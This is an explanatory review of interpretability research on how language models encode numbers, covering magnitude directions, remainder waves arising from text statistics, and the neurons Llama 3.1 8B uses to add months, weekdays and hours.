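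The angle is not very surprising, because the odd numbers from 1 to 9 and the even ones both average exactly 5, so a direction from the average odd number to the average even one should contain almost no information about magnitude. The direction that separates primes from composites was tilted towards the magnitude direction, at 68.8° to it, which is consistent with composites in this range being larger on average (6.75, compared with 4.25 for primes).

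The model also represented numbers in largely different subspaces for different tasks. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20 per cent of the variation in another, though a linear map could largely convert one task's arrangement of the numbers into another's. A magnitude direction fitted to one kind of sentence may therefore fail on another even if the model encodes size in both, which could help explain why Yuchi and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between ordinary and scientific notation. Hu and colleagues did not edit any hidden states, so their results don't show which of these directions the model uses.

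A model's judgment of how similar two numbers are can depend on their digits as well as their magnitude. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One depends on the ratio of the numbers and is approximately 1 − smaller/larger. The other, edit distance, is the number of single-character changes, additions or removals needed to turn one number into the other.

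| | 785 and 685 | 785 and 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio distance | 0.127 | 0.008 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 2 |

On average, ratio distance alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21 per cent, and the two together explained 73 per cent. Replacing ratio distance with the plain difference between the numbers lowered the combined figure to 57 per cent. Writing the numbers as "int(785)", which marks them as integers in program code, weakened but did not remove the influence of edit distance.

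This influence can lead to wrong answers. In a typical question, the researchers asked the models which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a required concentration of 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37 per cent of such questions, and in 47 per cent when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time in both cases.

Marjieh and colleagues interpret the effect of edit distance on the ratings as a sign that the models partly treat numbers as strings of text. But a model that encodes each digit separately, as Levy and Geva propose, would also rate 785 and 685 as similar because they share two digits, so the ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

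### Comparing numbers, and what else size is for

The most direct evidence that a model uses magnitude comes from comparison tasks. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers, which it always gets right for two-digit numbers. They searched layer 13 for a single direction along which they could copy a number's position from one prompt to another and change the model's answer. Doing so changed the answer in 94 per cent of 400 new examples with two-digit numbers.

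Although the researchers had not trained the direction to predict size, larger numbers sit further along it, and they summarise the trend with a logarithmic curve. The hidden states as a whole lie on a more complicated curved shape, but this one direction was enough to control the comparison.

In one example, the model had to compare 12 and 61. When the researchers replaced the position of 12 along this direction with that of 99, the model answered 12. It treated the first number as the larger one but still wrote that number's original digits, so it used this direction to choose which number to write and got the exact digits from elsewhere.

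The study also traced how the model compares two numbers. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two sizes lie along separate, nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in that layer's MLP then respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, much like the range rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic. Neurons in layer 15 combine these responses into a single signal for which number is larger, so this model finishes the comparison about halfway through its 28 layers. If Llama 3 8B works similarly, that would explain why Cacioli's edit at layer 23 of 32 had so little effect.

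The pairs in this experiment always had different first digits and differed by more than 10. Qwen reads one digit at a time, so a direction that mainly encoded the tens digit might also have passed the test. The researchers also don't claim that the model needs this direction, since it may have other ways to compare numbers.

Comparison becomes less reliable when numbers have units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger than the other and fell sharply when they were close. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained only 2 per cent of the variation in Qwen3 4B's preferences, while two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 per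 cent.

The model therefore seems to combine the number's size with the unit's size only crudely, without converting both lengths to the same scale. Cacioli's models showed a similar limitation, doing no better than chance at comparing durations or distances in mixed units even though their hidden states arranged both logarithmically.

A model could plausibly use magnitude to compare numbers that are clearly different and to give approximate quantities such as birth years. Magnitude may also help a model choose the right range for a sum, although in GPT-J the helix's linear component added only about 5 per cent of the full effect. It is poorly suited to comparing close numbers such as 347 and 348, and a model that reliably tells them apart probably uses their digits or remainders.

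## Periodic patterns that come from text statistics

In April 2026, Fu and colleagues showed that counts of how often each number occurs in text have peaks in their Fourier spectrum at periods 2, 5 and 10, even without a model. Researchers have often taken peaks at these periods as a sign that a model has learned remainders from text. A model could use these remainders to tell 347 from 348. Fu and colleagues then studied the conditions under which a probe can read remainders from a model's embeddings.

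### Why a count of numbers has peaks

People use round numbers far more often than other numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues analysed more than 1.7 million numbers from a large collection of British English in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (2023). The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. In their statistical model, a multiple of 10 is about twelve times as frequent as other numbers of similar size. A multiple of 5 that is not a multiple of 10, such as 345, has almost no advantage.

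The count still has a peak at period 5, because it takes equally strong waves of periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2 to build a jump at every tenth number. Marking the numbers that end in 7 takes waves of the same five periods. The habit of rounding in base ten is therefore enough to produce the periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL's embeddings.

Fu and colleagues found the peaks in every system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer designs such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the word embeddings GloVe and FastText, which are older than any large language model.

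### Large peaks without readable remainders

To compare designs, the researchers trained four models of 232 to 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. One was an LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s that reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Two others, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, were modern recurrent designs, and the fourth was a transformer. The researchers also trained two older kinds of word embedding, word2vec and PPMI, on the same text.

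The table gives the best κ score for linear probes that use the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 to predict each number's remainder after division by 10, which is its last digit. A κ of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| System | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| word2vec | 29.3 |
| PPMI | 27.1 |
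| LSTM | about 0 |
| Count of each number in the text | about 0 |

The transformer's score means the probe identified about 87 per cent of last digits correctly. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe did no better than guessing. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled the spectrum of the number counts, so its embeddings may contain little about numbers beyond how often they appear.

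Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections did. These connections, which transformers also use, add each layer's input to its output. The optimizer also mattered. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

Even in the transformer, the probes scored 96.1 for odd versus even but only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5. A number's last digit determines that remainder, so the information is there, but a linear probe cannot get it from the units circle. It needs a separate wave of period 5, which may be weaker in this model.

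### What the theorem proves

Fu and colleagues explain the gap between peaks and probes with a theorem. Suppose there are N numbers, and N is a multiple of the period T. Group the numbers by their remainder r after division by T. Let μ_r be the average embedding of a group and μ the average of all the embeddings. If Φ_T is the total strength of the waves with periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on, then

Φ_T / N = average over all groups of |μ_r − μ|²

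So these waves measure only how far apart the group averages are, not how widely the numbers in each group scatter around their average. A probe needs the groups to be compact as well as far apart.

The theorem shows that if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can read the remainder better than chance. It also shows that however large Φ_T is, for any ε > 0 there are embeddings from which no linear probe can read the remainder with an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

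The claim about Φ_T being zero is slightly too strong. If the numbers from 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the even and odd numbers both average zero, but guessing "even" for negative values and "odd" for positive ones is right four times out of six. The claim holds for logistic regression fitted to all the numbers, the kind of probe the researchers use. No linear classifier can be perfect when the averages are equal.

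To prove the other part, the researchers place every number on a single line:

e(n) = A × r + B × m

Here r is the remainder of n after division by T, and m is how many whole times T goes into n. For T = 10, the number 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. The table shows what happens to the numbers from 0 to 999 when A is 1 and B grows.

| B | Position of 347 | Best linear accuracy for the last digit | Strength at period 10 compared with neighbouring periods |
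|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.34 | 100% | 1,000,000 times |
| 1 | 41 | 10.9% | 100 times |
| 10 | 347 | 10.9% | The same |

With B = 0.01, all the numbers that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.99, and a probe can easily separate them from the rest. With B = 1, the peak is still a hundred times as strong as its surroundings, but 347 shares position 41 with 329, 338, 356, 365, 374, 383, 392, 401 and 410. These ten numbers all have different last digits, so no probe could tell the last digit from position 41.

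The total strength Φ₁₀ is the same in all three rows because it depends only on A. However, B = 10 makes the construction a straight line, e(n) = n, whose spectrum has no peak at period 10. The paper's proof uses values of B above 9, where period 10 is at most about 1.2 times as strong as its neighbours. This proves the claim about total strength, but B = 1 is a better example of a visible peak that a probe cannot use.

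The groups mix because r and m lie along the same direction. If they had separate directions, a probe could ignore m and read r perfectly. Real embeddings have many directions, so the researchers looked for the one in which the groups are best separated, relative to their scatter:

separation along a direction = variance between group averages / variance within groups

The LSTM's separation along its best direction was about a hundredth of the transformer's. A Fourier spectrum cannot show this difference because it sums each wave's strength over all coordinates and discards which directions the wave and the scatter occupy.

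### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and changed what it could learn from the text. In one experiment, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, so the numbers still followed each other in realistic sequences but no longer matched the surrounding words. In another, they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs in the whole collection. They also limited how many tokens, or how many numbers, the model could process together.

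| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | about 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, even the random resampling, so number frequencies alone can produce them. Frequencies alone are not enough to make remainders readable. The score of 45.0 with one number visible at a time means the words around a number carry a good deal of information about its last digit. The score of 28.8 after swapping suggests that sequences of numbers also carry some. The original text has both sources of information and gives a much better result than either alone.

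Probes can read some remainders that round numbers do not explain. In the small transformer, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 performed near chance. But when the researchers probed eight existing models, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the probes did much better on some of the larger ones. They scored 99.8 on Llama 3 8B for division by 3, and 84.4 and 92.0 on DeepSeek-V3 for division by 7 and 9. None of these divisors shares a factor with ten, so these models must have learned something about numbers that does not come from people's habit of rounding.

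### Learning remainders from sums alone

Models can also learn remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on additions, and these models learned remainders when numbers took up several tokens, but not when every number was a single token.

The difference comes from what the model has to write. Suppose it adds 123,612 and 456,555, with three digits per token. The last tokens add up to 612 + 555 = 1,167, so the model has to write 167 and carry 1. For each position i, the token of the answer is

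c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000

Every period that divides 1,000 can help with this calculation. These models also use the same table for embeddings and for scoring answers, so training them to produce the right remainders directly changes the embeddings.

When every number is a single token, as in 347 + 231 = 578, the sums never wrap around. The same examples would be correct if numbers wrapped around at 1,111, so they don't push the model towards periods that divide 1,000. Even with the same optimizer, AdamW, one run suddenly began to answer unseen sums correctly after long training, while another never did.

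To separate the effect of tokenization from that of longer numbers, the researchers also trained models on six-digit additions with two tokenizers. The model with three digits per token developed the peaks and readable remainders, but the model with most numbers as single tokens developed neither.

The experiments also varied the number base. In models trained on six-digit addition in base 10, probes for division by 2, 5 and 10 were perfectly accurate. In base 15, the periods were 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

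Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that in base 15, a digit's remainders after division by 3 and 5 together identify the digit, and a model can add each remainder separately. For 7 + 11, dividing each number by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and so leave a remainder of 0. Dividing each by 5 leaves remainders of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The only number below 15 with remainders 0 and 3 is 3, which is the last digit of 18 in base 15. The same method works in base 10 with remainders after division by 2 and 5. But 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so it has no two smaller factors whose remainders identify every digit.

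This explains why base 15 has different periods from base 10, but it doesn't fully explain the failure in base 16. The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 learned circles even though 113 is prime and cannot be split, so a model working in base 16 could have used a circle of period 16. Sums in base 16 also take several tokens, so the failure there suggests that wrapping around encourages a model to learn remainders but does not guarantee that it will.

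### How co-occurrence produces circles and curves

The data experiments suggest that readable remainders come from what appears near numbers in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how such co-occurrence can arrange words in a circle or along a curve. Their proofs apply to word embeddings like word2vec, which are learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other.

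For words i and j, let P_ij be how often they occur together, and P_i and P_j how often each occurs overall. The embeddings approximate the main patterns in a table with the entries

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i × P_j))

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues found that for months, this entry depends mostly on how far apart the months are. January relates to March much as June relates to August. Each row of the table is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the main patterns of any such table are waves. Month x gets the coordinates

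a₁ cos(2πx/12), a₁ sin(2πx/12), a₂ cos(2πx/6), a₂ sin(2πx/6), and so on

The association between two months weakens as the distance between them grows, so a₁ is the largest of these strengths. The pair with a period of 12 months therefore dominates, and the months form a circle.

How often two years co-occur also depends on the distance between them, but the sequence does not wrap around from 2020 to 1700. The slowest wave covers less than a full cycle, so the years form an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. A linear probe can decode the year from these waves, and its error shrinks as it uses more of them. Here too, a probe can recover a value without the model having a single direction for magnitude.

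The researchers tested the theory on embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and on hidden states from Gemma 2 2B. Both had the predicted shapes, though the fit was not perfect. The curve for years had kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily. In Gemma, years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar hidden states because the model reads one digit per token, so tokenization can also add a repeating pattern.

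When Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months occur together, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. Similarly, a model might learn about a number's last digit from the words around it, which would fit the score of 45.0 with only one number in view.

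The theory also helps to explain the experiment with resampled numbers. Words such as units still often appear next to numbers after the resampling, but when every number is drawn at random, these words are associated equally strongly with all numbers. Every number therefore has the same entries in the table M, whatever its last digit. But the model still has to predict 100 more often than 101, which probably leaves a trace of each number's frequency in the embeddings. This would account for the surviving peaks.

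The theory does not by itself predict a wave of period 10. An association between numbers that fades smoothly with distance gives long waves and ripples, as it does for years. A strong wave of period 10 would require the association to rise again at distances of 10, 20 and 30, for instance if 340 appeared more often with 350 than with 347. That is plausible in text full of round numbers, but Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states, not ordinary numbers.

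### Which earlier results depend on the peaks

Fu and colleagues criticize Zhou and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues for inferring too much from spectra. The criticism applies most clearly to the peaks in pre-trained embeddings. Probes have since confirmed that remainders are readable in GPT-2-XL, but Zhou and colleagues showed only peaks for RoBERTa and Phi-2 embeddings. The same caution applies to the strongest frequencies that Štefánik and colleagues found shared across models.

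The criticism applies less to the study of addition modulo 113. Round numbers were no more common than others in its training examples, and the researchers also traced the computation through the network's weights and removed individual frequencies.

Text statistics cannot explain the strongest results on GPT-2-XL either. A preference for round numbers would favour 100 whatever the question, but the waves in the model's scores for 15 + 93 combine to peak at 108. With the short waves removed from its attention outputs, the model got last digits wrong but stayed close to the correct sum. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed answers by patching in points from a fitted helix, while a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no useful effect. These experiments test what the models do with the waves, so their results hold regardless of where the waves came from.

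The experiment in which pre-trained embeddings helped GPT-2-small learn addition also stands, but it doesn't show which part of the embeddings helped. In a related test, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their transformers on six-digit and nine-digit additions. The one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. Both had the peaks, so the peaks alone don't explain the advantage. But resampling also destroys what a model could learn about size, so readable remainders may not be the whole reason. A more precise test would give GPT-2-small embeddings that keep the peaks and the information about size but have no readable remainders.

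## Months and hours added in base ten

Researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 in base ten to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They had tested whether the model moves six steps around a circle of twelve months, since language models place months and days of the week on circles, much as they do numbers.

### Circles for months and weekdays

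Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles with a method that does not assume a particular shape. Like Gould and colleagues, they used sparse autoencoders. Each feature adds a vector in its own fixed direction to the rebuilt hidden state, and training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. To rebuild a circle, the autoencoder tends to learn many features that point to different parts of it, so that each point needs only a few. Neighbouring features have similar directions, so sorting the features by similarity should put the whole circle in one group.

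The researchers sorted about 25,000 GPT-2-small features into 1,000 groups, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the main directions of variation. Among the roughly 500 groups they inspected, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They found the day and month circles again in Mistral 7B, where "winter" fell between December and January on the month circle.

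The researchers picked out these circles by eye, but they also scored all 1,000 groups automatically. A group scored highly if its two-dimensional pattern could not be split into two independent features or into features that are never active together. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 also has a circle of months but answered only 10 correctly, so the circle alone is not enough for a model to do this arithmetic. In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the starting month to another position on its circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing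 the whole hidden state.

The models therefore read the starting month from the circle. But any method of counting months needs the starting month, so the test doesn't show that the models count by turning the circle. The researchers also found a circle for the answer to weekday questions in late layers of Mistral 7B, after subtracting everything that the starting day and the number of days could explain separately. They suggested that the late MLP layers might use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, which would work directly on a circle of seven days.

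Later work suggests that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate points than a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's position towards Sunday, as if the circle recorded time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. Phrases about the weather moved days by similar amounts. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large shift off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Seven separate points would still be enough for counting in whole days.

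### Finding the layer that adds

Llama 3.1 8B does not treat four months after January and four months after November alike, although they are the same turn on a circle. Feucht and colleagues numbered the months from 1 to 12 and tested intervals of up to 24 months. The model was always right when the month's number and the interval added up to 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68.1 per cent for sums from 13 to 24 and to 30.8 per cent for larger ones. Larger sums usually involve longer intervals, which may be harder in any case, but the pattern suggests that the model counts from January.

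To find where the model does the counting, the researchers used distributed alignment search, the kind of search that Juan and colleagues later ran on Gemma 4. It looks for a few directions in the hidden state that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the columns of a matrix R are these directions, the experimenter changes the hidden state h to

h + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh)

This copies the coordinates along those directions from a source prompt into a target prompt and leaves everything else unchanged. If the source is "six months after October" and the target is "two months after April", copying the starting month should change the target's answer to December. The search adjusts R, but not the model, until such swaps have the predicted effect. Interchange accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer after the swap.

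The MLP in layer 18 stood out in each of the separate searches for months, weekdays, hours ("it is now 13:00. What time will it be in four hours?") and plain sums. The table gives the interchange accuracy at the last token of the prompt.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
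| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Interchange accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points just after this MLP, which is consistent with the MLP combining the month with the interval. In plain sums, the two numbers were harder to separate even before the MLP.

The test behind these scores is easier than it looks. The researchers drew thousands of pairs from the prompts that the model answered correctly, and for months there were only about 190 such prompts. The test pairs were new, but the prompts in them had almost certainly appeared in training pairs too.

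Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circles that Engels and colleagues had described. At the month's own token, their probes found a circle in many successive layers. At the last token, where the model combines the month with the interval, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, which is too late to explain a result already computed in layer 18. However, the probes covered only the five main directions of variation, so they could have missed a weaker circle. Engels and colleagues had seen the answer's circle only after subtracting the inputs.

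### From 6 + 8 to February, and back

A better test of the circle is to move results between tasks. If the model answers month questions by ordinary addition, "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August" should produce the same intermediate result, 14. Feucht and colleagues copied the result of a plain sum into month questions at layer 18, using the directions they had found for each task. Copying from "6 + 8 =" should make the model answer "February", whatever the month question was. This worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40 per cent of the time.

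The swap in the other direction is harder to explain with a circle of months. When the researchers copied the result for "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14. Over 60 per cent of such swaps produced the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none produced a month. The model also gave different numbers for questions with the same month as the answer, such as 9 and 21 for September. These are the same point on a twelve-month circle, so the hidden state at layer 18 must contain information that a position on that circle does not.

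The extra 100 is consistent with an encoding made of decimal circles, on which 14 and 114 have the same positions. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit when it counts months.

The results for weekdays were less tidy. When the researchers counted Monday as 1, the swaps consistently produced numbers that were 4 too high, as though Monday were 5. In another experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday was 0. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, which has the same last digit as 0. For weekdays the model relies mainly on features with periods 2, 5 and 10, which are the same for 0 and 10. But the researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

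To test the decimal circles directly, the researchers fitted probes to plain sums, with a cosine and a sine for every period up to 150. They kept the clearest short periods, which were 2, 5, 10 and 20, along with 50 and 100. Although the probes had been fitted only to sums, they showed the same decimal circles on the month, weekday and hour questions. The researchers then used the probes' directions to move the result to a chosen number. For example, "four months after March" gives 7, so moving every circle to its position for 6 should change the answer from July to June.

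On average, the edits worked in all four tasks, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size. Even then, they had little effect on some prompts, including "three months after January". Levy and Geva similarly needed a factor of 19 to flip digits. Goodfire, where much of the team works, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". At normal strength, the model probably also relies on information outside these directions.

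The same mechanism may not exist in other models. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B. When Juan and colleagues edited periodic components directly, Llama 3.1 8B gave the intended number as its top answer in 52 per cent of cases, but Gemma 4 12B did so in only about 5 per cent, which is close to chance. The questions also only counted forwards. "Four months before July" requires subtraction, and finding the number of months from July to September requires comparing two positions, so a model could handle either differently.

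### The 28 neurons

An MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has two sets of input weights, called gate and up, and its activation is a product:

activation = SiLU(gate · h) × (up · h)

The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

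Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors point mostly along the directions that carry the result. They set a threshold by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, passed it for plain sums. Sixteen neurons passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the original 28, except for one hours neuron.

The table shows the model's accuracy with either just these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in that MLP set to zero. The first three rows cover intervals of up to one full cycle.

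| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing the thousands of others left it at 86 per cent. General damage can't explain the drop, since removing far more neurons did much less harm. The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions. But the model still got nearly a quarter of the plain sums right without them, so other parts of the network must contribute. With only the 28 neurons left, most of the errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection may have missed some neurons with long periods.

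Each of the 28 neurons has an activation that rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each also writes mainly to the circle of its own period. The researchers illustrate this with "four hours after 18:00", for which the model has to add 18 and 4. These are the angles on four of the circles, leaving out full turns:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
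|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

It takes several neurons to produce such an angle. On each circle, a neuron's output is an arrow in a fixed direction. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses it. For instance, an arrow of length 0.309 at 0° and one of length 0.951 at 90° would add up to an arrow at 72° on the circle of period 10. The model's neurons point in less convenient directions, but for 18 + 4 their arrows add up to roughly the correct angle on each of the four circles. The longer periods help distinguish 22 from 2, 42 and 62.

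The result is what the Clock algorithm would give, and some of the neurons also perform the kind of multiplication it requires. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mostly the starting hour through one set of weights and mostly the interval through the other, whereas in plain sums every neuron reads both numbers through both sets. In one hours-task neuron of period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other part responds when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five, so their product depends on both numbers. This neuron also resembles the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues described, so it doesn't settle whether the model follows one formula or many rules.

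The two neurons with period 2 help separate the correct answer from its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. One is active when one number is even and the other is odd, and the other neuron is active only when both numbers are even. They push the hidden state in opposite directions. When the researchers removed just these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. The second neuron is again partly rule-like, since a wave that followed only the sum would respond in the same way to two odd numbers, whose sum is also even.

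### Why the right sum can give the wrong month

"Twenty months after October" should give 10 + 20 = 30 and then June, but Llama 3.1 8B gets it wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal result from such failed questions into a plain sum, the model gave the correct number 63 per cent of the time. It had often added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. Copying the results of plain sums into month questions led to similar errors, which also became more common as the sums grew.

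Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the later layers turn 14 into February. The model probably does not use a general ability to find remainders, because it does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24. It may have learned separately which month goes with each number, which would explain why it does worse on large sums that rarely come up in text about months.

In a follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) improved the model's answers without training it on any correct months. They extended the month questions to sums of up to 96, on which Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.3 per cent, then trained a small set of additional weights on questions with sums of up to 24. Training on the correct answers raised the overall score to 71.9 per cent. When they instead trained the weights only to bring the model's representations of the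 starting month and the interval at layer 18 closer to perfect circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the score rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent.

Sharper circles for the two inputs do not explain the gain by themselves. When Todd and colleagues copied the positions on those circles from the trained model into the original one, accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent, and copying random directions did no better. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most.

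Training on the hidden state at layer 18 can't change the weights of later layers, so the layers that turn sums into months did not change. They must be able to handle larger sums when they receive a better hidden state. Part of the improvement may come from the circles for the sum, which had also become sharper but which the researchers did not copy.
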